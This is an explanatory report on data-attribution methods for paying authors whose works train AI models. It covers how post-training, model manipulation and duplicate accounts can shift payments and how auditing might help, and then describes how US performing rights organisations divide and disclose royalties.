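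The experiment used NanoGPT, a small text generator with about 11 million parameters that writes one character at a time. Keating and colleagues trained it on the 20 most downloaded books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library, including *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Dracula*. They treated 15 of the books as works whose authors the developer had to pay and the other five as free to use, and repeated the experiment with five different divisions of the books.

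They then gave the model ten excerpts from each book to continue. The attributor scored training examples at five points in every continuation, or 1,000 points in total, and the 1,000 highest-scoring examples at each point split the payment equally. The 15 authors would get $0.75 of each dollar if the 20 books split the money equally, or if a perfect method credited every continuation to the book it started from. Before any post-training, both TRAK and LoGra gave the authors $0.72, which is a reasonable starting point.

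Keating and colleagues tried three versions of post-training. The mildest only trained the model further on the authors' books. The other two also made the model worse at the free books, to different degrees.

| Post-training | Authors' share of $1 under TRAK | Authors' share of $1 under LoGra | Accuracy on the authors' books | Judge names the right book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
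| Mildest | $0.65 | $0.67 | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| Middle | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Strongest | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48.4% | 82.1% |

Accuracy is how often the model correctly predicted the next character in passages it had not trained on. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged each continuation by picking the one book out of 20 that the text sounded most like. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

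Some authors lost far more than the average. Under TRAK, the worst-hit author's share fell from $0.13 to $0.05 in the middle version and to $0.01 in the strongest. Under LoGra, the strongest version cut the worst-hit author's share from $0.11 to $0.06.

In a separate demonstration, Keating and colleagues trained the model on only two scripts, *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*. After post-training, the model still wrote about Luke and the Death Star, but George Lucas's share under TRAK fell from $0.45 to $0.10, and the rest went to Shakespeare. TRAK did poorly even before post-training, when it assigned more than half of the money for a *Star Wars* passage to *Romeo and Juliet*.

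Keating and colleagues conclude that the developer can get more value out of the authors' books while paying less for them. The judge's scores support this, but accuracy on the books fell in every version, even the one that did nothing but train on them. Keating and colleagues suspect overfitting, where the model memorises the passages it trained on and becomes worse at predicting others. Memorising would also raise the judge's scores, because a continuation containing a character's name or a remembered sentence is easy to recognise. The scores therefore show that the text was still recognisable, but not that it was as good as before.

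The strongest version arguably fails Keating and colleagues' own condition that the developer keep nearly all the value it had. The middle version is a more serious warning, since it lowered accuracy by ten points and cut the authors' share by about a third under TRAK. The paper has no error bars because repeating the runs was too expensive. The mildest version's drop of a few cents could therefore be partly due to the run-to-run noise that affects all attribution, but the larger drops under TRAK are probably too big to be explained by noise.

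### Why well-learned work can score low

A training example's influence score depends on its gradient, which measures how much the model would change if it trained on that example again. When the model already predicts an example almost perfectly, training on it again would change the model little, so its gradient and influence score are both close to zero, even if the model learned a lot from it earlier.

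For classifiers, the algorithm in *TRAK* (2023) weights each training example by one minus the probability the model gives to the right answer. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes how to extend the method to text by treating the prediction of each next word-piece as a classification.

Suppose a passage from a novel matches a generated sentence twice as closely as a passage from a free book does. If the model gives the right next character a probability of 0.6 in both passages, the novel scores 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the free book scores 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, so the novel ranks first. Further training on the novel then raises the probability for its passage to 0.9. The novel's score falls to 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the free book ranks first and the novelist earns less, even though the model has learned the novel better.

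Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, named this effect the low-loss penalty. They were studying how to find harmful examples slipped into training data, not royalties, but their test shows how badly the scores can go wrong. They trained an image classifier on 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as airplanes. Without the zeros, the classifier's answers for new handwritten zeros were close to a coin toss. With them, it always answered "airplane". The 150 zeros were clearly responsible, yet none of the standard methods consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential examples, and influence functions ranked frog photographs highest.

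The classifier had learned the zeros so well that their loss was often thousands of times smaller than the photographs' loss. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that, for common loss functions with a single output, an example with a lower loss always has a smaller gradient with respect to that output. They also explain that the problem is worse for groups of similar examples, because learning one helps the model learn the others, so all of them end up with a low loss. An author whose books share a style could lose royalties in the same way, since each page makes the others easier to predict.

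A low score for one of the 150 zeros is partly right, because the other 149 would have taught the model the same thing. But the 150 low scores add up to a low total, even though removing the whole group would change the model greatly. Leave-one-out values are unfair to similar archives for the same reason, except that here the overlap is within one contributor's own work.

The opposite error is to reward examples that the model has learned badly. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, which introduced LoGra, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) found that plain influence functions frequently rank unusual texts with very large gradients as the most valuable. In *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (2024), the top-ranked examples always contained word-pieces with large gradients, but retraining without those examples sometimes changed the model little or not at all. Royalties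 can therefore go to texts that taught the model almost nothing.

One remedy is to ignore the length of each gradient and compare only its direction. When Hammoudeh and Lowd scaled every gradient to the same length, the handwritten zeros took all five top places. Choe and colleagues instead divided each example's score by its influence on itself. Either change should weaken the link between the model learning a book well and the developer paying less for it, but Keating and colleagues left defences to future work, so it is unknown how much either would protect authors from a developer's post-training. Using equal-length gradients may also have a drawback, since Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that it pushed fragments of a few words into the top ranks.

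Another remedy is to measure influence throughout training instead of only at the end. In the test with handwritten zeros, methods that used saved copies of the model from different stages did much better than methods that used only the final model, because the zeros still had a high loss early on. Post-training could not undo scores already recorded. But the payment then depends partly on when the attributor measures. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2026) showed in a toy model that one example's influence on another can peak sharply or even switch from positive to negative as the model learns.

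### Raising the score of a chosen example

The developer in the NanoGPT experiment did not know the method, so it could not control the scores precisely through post-training. *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies a developer that knows the influence formula and wants to raise the score of one particular example. In the paper's scenario, a data seller colludes with whoever trains the model. The same ability would let a developer rank its own royalty-free data higher and contributors' work lower.

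An earlier version of the paper, *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024), describes experiments on logistic regressions, which are simple classifiers that add up weighted features of an input. The models had between about 76,000 and 206,000 parameters and took their features from ResNet50, an existing image network. The researchers picked 50 training images at random from each of three standard collections and tried to move each one to first place in the influence ranking while keeping the altered model's accuracy close to that of the honestly trained model.

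| Image collection | Honest accuracy | Moved to first place, accuracy within 3 points | Moved to first place, no limit on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 92.2% | 88% | 94% |
| Caltech-101 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% |

Even without a limit on accuracy, the altered models lost only 3.8 to 5.7 points. The obvious approach, training harder on the chosen image, had a success rate of zero in all three collections. The low-loss penalty probably explains this, since extra training on an image also shrinks its gradient. Keating and colleagues similarly found that less emphasis on the free books, rather than more, raises those books' scores.

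Yadav and colleagues also tested whether the altered model would still favour the chosen image when the attributor used test images the developer had not seen. It did so more often when success meant a place in a longer list of top examples, so keeping the test outputs secret would help contributors most when the payment rule rewards only a few top examples. Yadav and colleagues also prove that, for some datasets, no logistic regression can lift a certain example into the top places. This protects some data, but the proof shows only that such cases exist, and a contributor can't easily tell whether theirs is one.

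In another test they changed only how confident a classifier was in its labels. The labels stayed the same, so an accuracy test could not have revealed the change. But the influence scores changed enough that a second model, trained with weights based on those scores, became up to 16% less fair to different groups of people. A text generator would be harder to alter without detection, because its confidence affects which words it produces.

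The results of both studies have the same cause. Many different sets of parameters can make a model behave in almost the same way, but influence scores depend on the particular set. Users see only the behaviour, so the developer can choose among similar models, including ones for which it owes contributors less.

### Would a commercial developer gain from it?

A developer that degrades its model to save on royalties may lose more than it saves. Suppose a service earns $10 million a year and pays 10% of that, $1 million, in royalties, except that the developer keeps whatever the rule assigns to free works. In the middle version of the NanoGPT experiment, the authors' share under TRAK would fall from $720,000 to $470,000, saving the developer $250,000, or 2.5% of its revenue. The developer would lose money if the worse text drove away more than about one customer in forty. Under LoGra the saving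 would be only $110,000. The incentive to degrade the model grows with the royalty rate and shrinks if part of the payment is a fixed licensing fee, as *What's a Credit Worth?* proposes.

The mildest version of post-training might tempt a developer more, because it might want to train further on popular authors anyway. At the same royalty rate, this would save $70,000 under TRAK, with no downside if the developer could avoid the overfitting. Payments could also fall without anyone intending it, because a team that tried several kinds of post-training and kept the cheapest acceptable model would gradually select for low payments.

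Both studies used tiny models by commercial standards. An 8-billion-parameter model is about 700 times larger than the NanoGPT model, which was also trained only on the twenty books under audit. In a commercial model, contributors' works may be a small part of an enormous training set, and making the model worse at free material could damage much of what customers pay for. However, the low-loss penalty follows from the formula, not the model's size. *Small-to-Large Generalization* reports that data influences models consistently across scale, which is some reason to take small experiments seriously, but post-training might not distort the scores to the same degree in larger models. Keating and colleagues plan tests on models of 8 billion to 30 billion parameters, which should largely settle whether the results hold at that scale.

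The choice of attribution method matters more. The worst result, a loss of almost two-thirds of the authors' share, came from TRAK, which ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor when Choe and colleagues tried it on models with more than a billion parameters. LoGra ran on an 8-billion-parameter model, and in the NanoGPT experiment the loss with LoGra was only about a sixth. That smaller loss is the better guide if large developers use LoGra or something like it, though it would still matter to most authors. Keating and colleagues do not explain why the two methods gave such different results.

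TRAK has some theoretical support, but not where contributors need it. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that TRAK separates highly influential examples from weakly influential ones, even though it can get their exact order badly wrong. The proof assumes that the model's parameters minimise the training loss on the data in question, so the guarantee no longer applies once post-training moves the parameters away from that point. Errors in the order also matter when a payment rule has a cut-off, because they can put an example on the wrong side of it.

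### Would an auditor notice?

If a developer altered the model and then followed the agreed method, an auditor who repeated the attribution would get the same figure. Yadav and colleagues argue that nobody can detect an altered model without access to the training process or its logs. An auditor who can submit test examples can catch invented scores more easily, because they usually don't follow the formula. A developer that wants to cheat therefore has a reason to alter the model instead of the scores.

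The attributor in the NanoGPT experiment could still have noticed something by checking how well the model predicted each book, because it held both the model and the books. After the middle and strongest versions of post-training, the model should predict the free books unusually badly, and a developer would have to explain why its model had become worse at predicting books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Keating and colleagues report accuracy only for the authors' books, so the size of this signal is unclear. The mildest version would leave a much weaker trace, since it was not designed to make the model worse at anything.

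Yadav and colleagues suggest checking whether the model is at a low point of its training loss, as influence functions assume. This check suits logistic regression, but large language models rarely reach such a point even when the developer is honest, so it would raise many false alarms. The researchers also suggest a cryptographic proof that the developer trained the model honestly, which would help only if the contract defined which post-training counted as honest.

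Comparing the model before and after post-training would be more practical. The attributor would score both versions with the same method and measure how much each contributor's share had changed. On the 8-billion-parameter model, Choe and colleagues processed about 4,700 word-pieces a second on one graphics processor. At that speed, preparing a billion word-pieces, or several thousand novels, would take about 59 hours and cost roughly $240 at the rental price they quote. The developer would have to keep the earlier version and hand it over, which a licence could require.

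A drop between the two versions would not prove that the developer meant to cut anyone's pay. Keating and colleagues stress that each operation they used has an ordinary technical justification, so a developer could plausibly deny any other motive. Extra training on an author's books is easy to defend, but deliberately making a model worse at public-domain classics is much harder to explain. A contract could avoid disputes over motive by limiting how far a contributor's share may fall between the two versions, whatever the reason.

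## Would publishing the method and the scores help contributors check them, or help some to cheat?

A limit on how far a contributor's share may fall is useful only if someone outside the company can see the scores. But developers have a good reason to keep the scores and the method private, because contributors who know how the attributor measures influence could shape their work to score highly. When the payment pool is fixed, every dollar a cheat gains comes from another contributor, so secrecy could also protect honest contributors.

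Companies that use algorithms to judge people often defend secrecy by saying that disclosure would help people game the system. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020), an economic analysis, notes that most firms give this reason, but it identifies a broad range of conditions in which a firm does better by being open. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) calls blanket claims that disclosure leads to gaming "over-blown". Strandburg told NYU Law that the argument sometimes seemed to be an excuse for avoiding a debate about trade secrets.

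Cofone and Strandburg ask how closely a measure tracks what should decide the outcome, how easily people can change it, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions. Influence scores track contributions only loosely, as the comparisons with retraining showed. How easily a contributor can change them depends on the work. Nobody can change a song released in 1995, and an attributor can compare the file it receives with the recording on sale. A photograph or text made for a training set has no earlier version to compare it with, so the case for secrecy is strongest for such works.

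### Raising a score without seeing it

*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024, not the Wang and Deng who proposed Shapley royalties) measured how much a dishonest contributor could gain. In its scenario, a developer collects data in rounds, retrains its model each time and pays contributors according to their data's influence. The dishonest contributor joins in the second round, when most of the training data is unchanged, and cannot see the other contributors' data, the test items, the model's parameters or any attribution score.

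Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of cheat. One knew what kind of data the developer used and how it trained the model. The other could only submit inputs to the earlier model and read its predictions. Both made small changes to genuine examples before handing them in. For each test item, the 100 training examples with the highest scores shared the payment equally. The table gives each cheat's payment as a percentage of what the unaltered examples would have earned.

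| Model and attribution method | Cheat knew the kind of data and the training method | Cheat saw only predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple digit classifier, influence functions | 456% | 644% |
| Small digit network, Data Shapley | 286% | 195% |
| Larger digit network, TRAK | 417% | 596% |
| Photograph classifier, TRAK | 217% | 185% |
| NanoGPT trained on Shakespeare, TRAK | not tested | 263% |

In the first row, the cheater supplied 100 of the 11,000 training images. Unaltered images would have earned the cheater 0.98% of the money, but the altered ones earned 6.31%. From a $1 million pool, the cheater would collect $63,100 instead of $9,800, and the other contributors would lose $53,300 in total.

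This happens because examples that the model predicts badly tend to score high, the reverse of the low-loss penalty. Random changes of the same size made little difference to the payment in two of three image tests and raised it by about a third in the other.

On balance, the experiment weakens the case for secrecy, though it used only small models. The cheats succeeded even though the developer hid the scores, the parameters and the other contributors' data, and the better-informed cheat earned more in only two of the four comparisons. That cheat planned the changes with a simpler scoring method than the ones the developer used, so it did not need to know the exact method. The same secrecy leaves an honest contributor with no way to check a payment.

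Contributors may not need technical skill to manipulate their scores. *Investigating Domain-Specific Attacks on Data Attribution* (2026), a student project on music models, found that simple changes based on chords and motifs shifted the scores.

Published scores would let a cheat use trial and error from one round to the next, but Wang and colleagues did not test what a cheat could do with them. Contributors already get some of this feedback from their own payments, and could learn from those payments as Keating and colleagues expect developers to do.

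Cheating is also possible when contributors train a model together. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes, which a central server combines. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) describes ten participants who built an image classifier this way and received Shapley-style scores. In one test, the lowest-ranked participant moved up to second place by adding synthetic examples to its training data. Its share rose from 5.5% to 16.8%, while the model's accuracy went from 76.8% to 77.6%.

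In nine tests, each with a different combination of image dataset and network, this participant always started last and finished between second and seventh. The scoring rule rewards participants who fill gaps in the shared data, and small advantages add up over many rounds. Participants who already ranked near the top gained little. Accuracy rose in three tests, which suggests that the participant had earned some of the extra credit, but it fell by about four points in two others. A standard defence, which discards contributions that look different from the rest, caught the cheat in at most 2% of rounds, compared with the 10% expected from picking a participant at random.

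Authors and musicians usually hand over finished works and take no part in training, so this result matters more to organisations such as hospitals that train a shared model. The same is true of a test in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025), where participants increased their Shapley values by up to 210% by supplying different data for the retraining runs that measure influence. A developer can prevent this by keeping its own copy of each work.

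### One contributor with two accounts

Secrecy gives even less protection against a contributor who registers twice, because the contributor only needs to know that the developer values each account separately. Suppose two photographers hold identical archives worth 60 to a model, and a second copy adds nothing. Whoever joins first adds 60 and the other adds 0, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of 30, and each receives $30 from a $60 pool.

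One photographer then registers the same archive again under another name. Each of the three accounts now comes first in a third of the joining orders, so each receives $20. The photographer with two accounts collects $40, and the honest photographer's payment drops from $30 to $20, although the model has not changed. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar described this problem in *A Marketplace for Data* (2018).

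A third account would raise the cheat's total to $45, and a fourth to $48. Burnat and Davidson (2026) point out in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* that a charge for extra accounts limits the cheating, because each new account adds less than the one before. If each extra account cost $4, the cheat would stop at three, since a fourth would bring in only $3.

A cheat can still gain by copying under a different formula, the Banzhaf value, if the developer divides a fixed pool. The Banzhaf value averages what a contributor adds over all possible groups, instead of over all joining orders, and *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) shows that copying does not raise a contributor's total value under it. In the example, two accounts have Banzhaf values of 30 each. When the cheat adds a third account, each has a value of 15,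 so the cheat's total stays at 30 but the honest photographer's falls to 15. If the developer then converts the values into shares of a $60 pool, the cheat's two accounts get $40 again. Any rule that pays out a fixed pool and treats identical accounts alike has this result.

Another option is to reduce payments for similar data. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) explains that this also penalises honest contributors whose data is naturally alike, and leaves part of the money undistributed.

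Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can both pay every account its exact Shapley value and prevent contributors from gaining by opening extra accounts. Their counterexample involves no copying. Suppose two contributors' data is worth $60 together and nothing apart, so each receives $30. One of them then divides their data between two accounts, and the data is now worth $60 only if all three accounts are included. Each account gets $20, so the contributor with two accounts gets $40.

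Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to calculate values for clusters of matching material instead of for accounts. The attributor uses file fingerprints, similarity measures or source records to group copies and near-copies into clusters. It keeps one item from each set of duplicates, calculates each cluster's value, and divides the money among the cluster's owners. Burnat and Davidson call the result a quotient semivalue because the method works with any semivalue, a family of averages that includes the Shapley and Banzhaf values.

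In a simulated market with eight contributors, a cheat who copied data across two accounts earned 1.74 times the honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value. Clustering reduced this to 0.96 times. It did not reduce the gain for a cheat who divided data among three accounts without copying it, who earned 1.60 times the honest payment without clustering and 1.61 times with it. That gain disappeared only when the attributor knew who owned each account.

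Clustering alone does not help the honest photographer either. The two archives form one cluster worth $60, and if its three accounts share that equally, the cheat, who holds two of them, still gets $40. Burnat and Davidson note that nobody can tell from the data whether one person or two people own a pair of identical accounts. Clustering can also help a cheat by wrongly grouping unrelated contributors. With a false-merge rate of 40% and equal division within clusters, a cheat earned 2.46 times the honest payment, more than without clustering.

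*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead values each work separately and adds up the results. A contributor's total then stays the same however they divide the same works among accounts. But a copy still counts as an extra work, so the attributor also has to remove duplicates.

Someone has to check who the contributors are. STIM approached its first songwriters and publishers individually, which makes a false account much harder to open than on a site where anyone can upload. A public list of works and owners would also help, because a photographer could then find their own archive listed under a stranger's name.

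### What an honest contributor could check

If a developer published the method, its settings and every contributor's score, contributors could check how the developer turned scores into payments. A songwriter would notice if the developer started splitting each payment among the top ten works instead of the top two. Two publishers with the same text could confirm that they had received the same score.

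Checking the score itself is much harder. In the earlier example with contributors A, B and C, the Shapley values were 30, 30 and 20, and C received $250 from a $1,000 pool. Suppose the developer falsely moves 10 of C's points to its own data. The published scores are then 30, 30, 10 and 10, which still add up to 80. C calculates a share of 10/80, or $125, which matches the payment.

To discover the false score, C would need either the model or the other contributors' works, depending on the method. Publishing the method provides neither, so contributors would still have to trust that the developer had run it on the right model.

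### Publishing now, publishing later or showing an auditor

The developer's argument still counts against full publication, because detailed scores could help cheats improve from one round to the next. Publishing only the general method and the payment rule would probably add little to the risk, since Wang and colleagues' cheats did well without knowing either the method or the scores. Honest contributors would also learn which rules the developer had agreed to follow.

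Secrecy also has a drawback. *The CoinAlg Bind* (2026) describes the same dilemma in trading algorithms that many investors share. If the algorithm is public, outside traders can reduce its profits, but an insider can take value from the other investors only if it is secret. A developer that keeps its method and scores secret could similarly underpay contributors, because it measures what it owes them.

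Delaying publication would only partly address the concern about cheating. It works for details that change every time, such as the random seeds and test outputs, because contributors could not reuse them to cheat. It helps less with details that stay the same. Wang and colleagues' cheating methods relied entirely on information from the previous round, which was still useful because most of the training data had carried over. A contributor who finds an error also needs a right to back payment that lasts longer than the delay.

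A delay may even make gaming do more harm. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies decisions such as college admissions, where applicants may know last year's rule but not this year's. It proves that a decision-maker who hides the current rule can make many times more mistakes in the worst case, partly because applicants who guess wrongly change their applications even when this cannot help them. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the extra error from secrecy the "price of opacity" and gives a condition under which openness is better. Both studies concern accepting or rejecting people, so they don't show that secrecy would backfire for royalties.

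The best answer to the argument for secrecy is to give an auditor the model, the works, the settings and the seeds, so that it can repeat the calculation while contributors learn nothing that would help them cheat. The auditor would have found C's missing 10 points, and could check whether one archive appeared under two names. It would not detect that a developer had altered the model before measuring it unless it also received the earlier version. Contributors would have to trust the auditor, although a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, might reduce the trust required.

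A developer can publish some of the information and have an auditor check the rest. A 2019 EU regulation requires partial publication from online platforms. According to the European Parliament, they must state the main factors that determine their rankings, but need not reveal information that would, with reasonable certainty, let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. The regulation does not cover royalties, and the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists it among the laws that the proposal would repeal. A similar rule for attribution would have the developer publish the method and the payment rule, give each contributor their own scores, and show everything else only to the auditor. Contributors need at least their own scores, because a sudden fall may be the only sign that they should ask for an audit.

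## How do performing rights organisations divide money, and what can members check?

The two largest performing rights organisations (PROs) in the United States are ASCAP (the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, founded in 1914) and BMI (Broadcast Music, Inc., founded in 1939). They base most payments on records of which songs people performed and the rest on estimates.

Performing rights organisations (PROs) sell businesses a blanket licence, which gives them the right to perform every song in a PRO's repertoire for one fee. The U.S. Copyright Office explained in *Issues Related to Performing Rights Organizations* (2025) that bars, theatres and dance halls are too numerous, and each performance too fleeting, for songwriters to license every use themselves. The fee is usually a flat sum or a percentage of the business's revenue and does not depend on which songs the business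 plays, so the PRO has to find out separately which songwriters earned the money. ASCAP reported revenue of $1.835 billion for 2024 and says it returns nearly 90 cents of every dollar to its members.

### Full counts, samples and stand-ins

In comments to the Copyright Office, ASCAP (2025) said it counts every performance in a medium when the data costs little compared with the licence fees from that medium. If a full count costs too much, ASCAP takes a sample that outside survey experts design to cover every region, time of day and size of licensee. If even a sample costs too much, it uses a proxy, dividing the money according to performances elsewhere. BMI described a similar system.

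| Where people hear the song | ASCAP's source | BMI's source |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming services | Electronic reports of all music played | Play-by-play reports |
| Commercial radio | Audio recognition of stations in its survey | Monitoring of a large percentage of licensed stations |
| Concerts | Setlists from higher-grossing tours and festivals and from notable venues | Setlists from the top 300 tours and festivals each quarter |
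| Bars, restaurants and similar venues | Proxy | Proxy |

A random sample is fair on average but unreliable for songs that are rarely played. Suppose a PRO listens to one broadcast hour in a hundred and counts each performance it hears as a hundred. It will hear a hit with 5,000 plays about 50 times, and the hit's payment will usually be within about 15% of the right amount. A song with 50 plays has a 60% chance of earning nothing, and if the PRO hears it once, it earns double what it should. Over many years, its writer would be paid about the right amount in total.

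Errors from a proxy don't even out in this way, because a song performed only in bars never appears in the data from radio or streaming. PROs accept this because each bar pays so little. BMI says its blanket licence often costs a bar just over a dollar a day. If a bar has bands on 100 nights a year and they play 30 songs a night, the fee comes to about 12 cents a song, so almost any method of identifying the songs would use up the money.

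### From a performance to a payment

ASCAP turns performances into credits and credits into dollars. An explainer by HowStuffWorks gives the calculation as:

**use weight × licensee weight × "follow the dollar" weight × time-of-day weight × general licensing allocation + radio premium = credits**

- **Use weight** depends on how a programme uses the music. A song that a singer performs on screen counts for more than background music.
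- **Licensee weight** reflects the size of the station's licence fee.
- **"Follow the dollar"** keeps money in the medium it came from, so radio fees pay for performances on radio.
- **Time of day** raises or lowers the credits according to when the performance took place.
- **The general licensing allocation** adds money from bars, shops and other venues that report no performances of their own.
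- **The radio premium** is a bonus for songs whose radio plays pass a threshold in a quarter.

Suppose a television performance has a use weight of 1, a licensee weight of 2, a "follow the dollar" weight of 1, a time-of-day weight of 0.75 and a general licensing allocation of 1.1. Multiplying these gives 1.65 credits. If a credit is worth $8 that quarter and the writer owns half the song, the writer receives $6.60. If the same song were background music, with a use weight of 0.2, the writer would receive $1.32.

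ASCAP calls this system "objective and agnostic" because a performance starts with the same value whether the song's writer is unknown or a chart-topper. But hits earn more per play through the radio premium. Someone also had to decide how much background music is worth relative to a featured song (a fifth, though the current figure may differ), and counting performances can't settle that.

The proxy has a larger effect on local musicians. Suppose a small PRO represents only three songs and collects $900,000 from radio and $100,000 from bars. Song C gets no radio play but accounts for half of all bar performances.

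| Song | Share of radio plays | Radio money | Share of bar performances | Bar money using radio as a proxy | Bar money with a full count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | $720,000 | 30% | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| B | 20% | $180,000 | 20% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| C | 0% | $0 | 50% | $0 | $50,000 |

If the PRO doesn't count bar performances, song C earns nothing, and the $50,000 it would have earned goes to song A. The PRO still pays out $100,000 in total. But if counting the bar performances cost $60,000, only $40,000 would be left to divide. Song C's writer would receive $20,000 instead of nothing, but the three writers together would receive $60,000 less. The PRO has to choose between paying a few members more accurately and paying members more in total.

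Both PROs let songwriters report performances that the PROs' surveys miss. Through ASCAP's OnStage portal, members who have played at an unsurveyed venue submit the date, place and songs, and ASCAP pays every ASCAP writer and publisher of those songs. The amount depends on the venue's licence fee, so one performance in a small bar earns very little. BMI Live accepts reports covering up to six months of concerts. These programmes would help song C if its writer played it on stage, but not if the bar played a recording.

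### Royalties without an owner

ASCAP pays for a performance only if the member has registered the song, a licence covered the performance, someone reported it, and ASCAP can match the report to an entry in its database. A misspelled title can prevent an automatic match, although ASCAP says it tries to correct such errors and records the corrections for future use.

The largest American example of unmatched money involves mechanical royalties, which are separate from performance royalties and which streaming services owe for reproducing and distributing songs. The Music Modernization Act created a blanket licence for this use, which the Mechanical Licensing Collective administers. In 2021, streaming services gave the collective about $424 million in accumulated royalties that they had not matched to songwriters. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) decided in June that the collective should keep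 its role, and reported that most commenters strongly supported it.

The collective also publishes a match rate, the percentage of royalties it has linked to registered songs. A high match rate means that little money lacks a claimant, but it doesn't prove that the registered claimant wrote the song or that the streaming service counted the plays correctly.

Unmatched money also creates a conflict of interest between members. Under the Act, the collective may eventually divide unclaimed royalties among the copyright owners it has identified, in proportion to their market share. A large publisher therefore has less reason than an obscure songwriter to want that songwriter found. An AI developer would likewise have little incentive to identify the owners of unlabelled works if their share went back into the pool, and it would gain by leaving them unidentified if it kept the money.

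### What members can see and contest

ASCAP publishes its distribution rules, gives members detailed statements online and lets them review its records of their own distributions. If a statement omits a performance in a surveyed medium, the member can report it, and ASCAP will correct the payment. BMI publishes a royalty policy manual and in 2024 introduced an online dashboard of members' earnings. According to the Copyright Office's record of the comments, BMI was also considering adding the venue and date of live performances to its quarterly statements. Global Music Rights, a smaller organisation, keeps its distribution terms confidential but shows them to its own songwriters and publishers.

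With these documents, a member can find a missing performance, a wrong ownership share or a wrong weight. The credit value is harder to check because it depends on the total money and on every other member's credits. Money from bars and shops is even harder to check. Hunter Williams wrote in a comment to the Copyright Office that PRO statements do not report general licensing income, except for live music for which artists submit setlists.

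An ASCAP member who still disagrees can complain to its Board of Review, which members elect. Under BMI's contracts with songwriters, disputes go to arbitration. Both routes help most when the member can point to a mistake under the published rules. A songwriter who thinks the proxy itself is unfair has to persuade ASCAP's board, which members also elect, to change the rule.

On paper, ASCAP members have much stronger rights. Since 1941 ASCAP has operated under a consent decree, a court-approved settlement of a US government antitrust case. The current version, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Second Amended Final Judgment*, dates from 2001. It would require ASCAP to divide money mainly by objective surveys of performances, have an independent expert review the design of its counts and samples, and disclose its formula clearly. It would also entitle any member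 who asked in writing to enough information to determine exactly how ASCAP had calculated their payment.

None of these terms is in force, because each takes effect only when BMI's decree contains a matching term, and BMI's decree still has none. This condition is meant to keep ASCAP from being at a competitive disadvantage. ASCAP says it generally follows the terms anyway, and it may well do so, but a member cannot ask the court to enforce a voluntary practice.

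Under a 1960 order, ASCAP had to file certain changes to its distribution formulas with the Department of Justice or the court, or obtain their approval. The Department gave up this role in 2001, even though it had access to ASCAP's records. In a memorandum that ASCAP quotes, it explained that neither it nor the court had a practical standard for judging whether a new formula reflected the relative value of different music. Whoever audits an AI developer will face the same difficulty unless the contract defines a correct payment share.

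The Department expected competition to protect members better, since a dissatisfied songwriter could join another PRO. Songwriters can leave ASCAP or BMI every two years. But leaving only helps songwriters who know they are underpaid and can find a PRO that counts performances differently. All the PROs that answered the Copyright Office's question about this use proxy or survey data to some extent.

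### Do estimates short-change lesser-known songwriters?

Three members of Congress asked the U.S. Copyright Office a version of this question in 2024. The Office received more than 5,000 comments and in November 2025 sent the lawmakers a summary of them, which makes no new recommendations (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025). More than 4,600 of the comments were nearly identical letters from ASCAP members, so the number of comments on each side is a poor guide to how songwriters in general feel.

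Among the critics, the National Independent Venue Association argued that proxies favour the most commercially successful songwriters, and that small venues end up funding royalties for people who never play there. It cited its own unpublished study, which found that 94% of the songs at small venues were by the artists performing them, many of whom belonged to no PRO. The Artist Rights Institute and two co-signers argued that anything short of a full count will miss local artists, just as radio samples miss new ones. They also proposed giving songwriters a right to audit their royalties, like the audit rights in recording contracts.

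None of the PROs that responded thought its methods disadvantaged lesser-known writers. ASCAP pointed out that streaming services now report plays for far more writers than radio ever did. BMI argued that its data from radio, streaming and concerts closely approximates the mix of established and rising songwriters that bars are likely to play, but it offered no measurement of what bars play. The National Music Publishers' Association added that every dollar a PRO spends on counting plays comes from songwriters and publishers.

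Self-reporting partly addresses the criticism. If most performers at small venues write their own songs, they can report exactly what they played. Richard Paul, an independent songwriter without big hits, told the Office that he had been paid after submitting his setlists. But he complained that ASCAP does not forward his lists to BMI, so his co-writers there may miss out on royalties. The National Independent Talent Organization said it had heard repeatedly that reporting was too cumbersome for the money it brought in.

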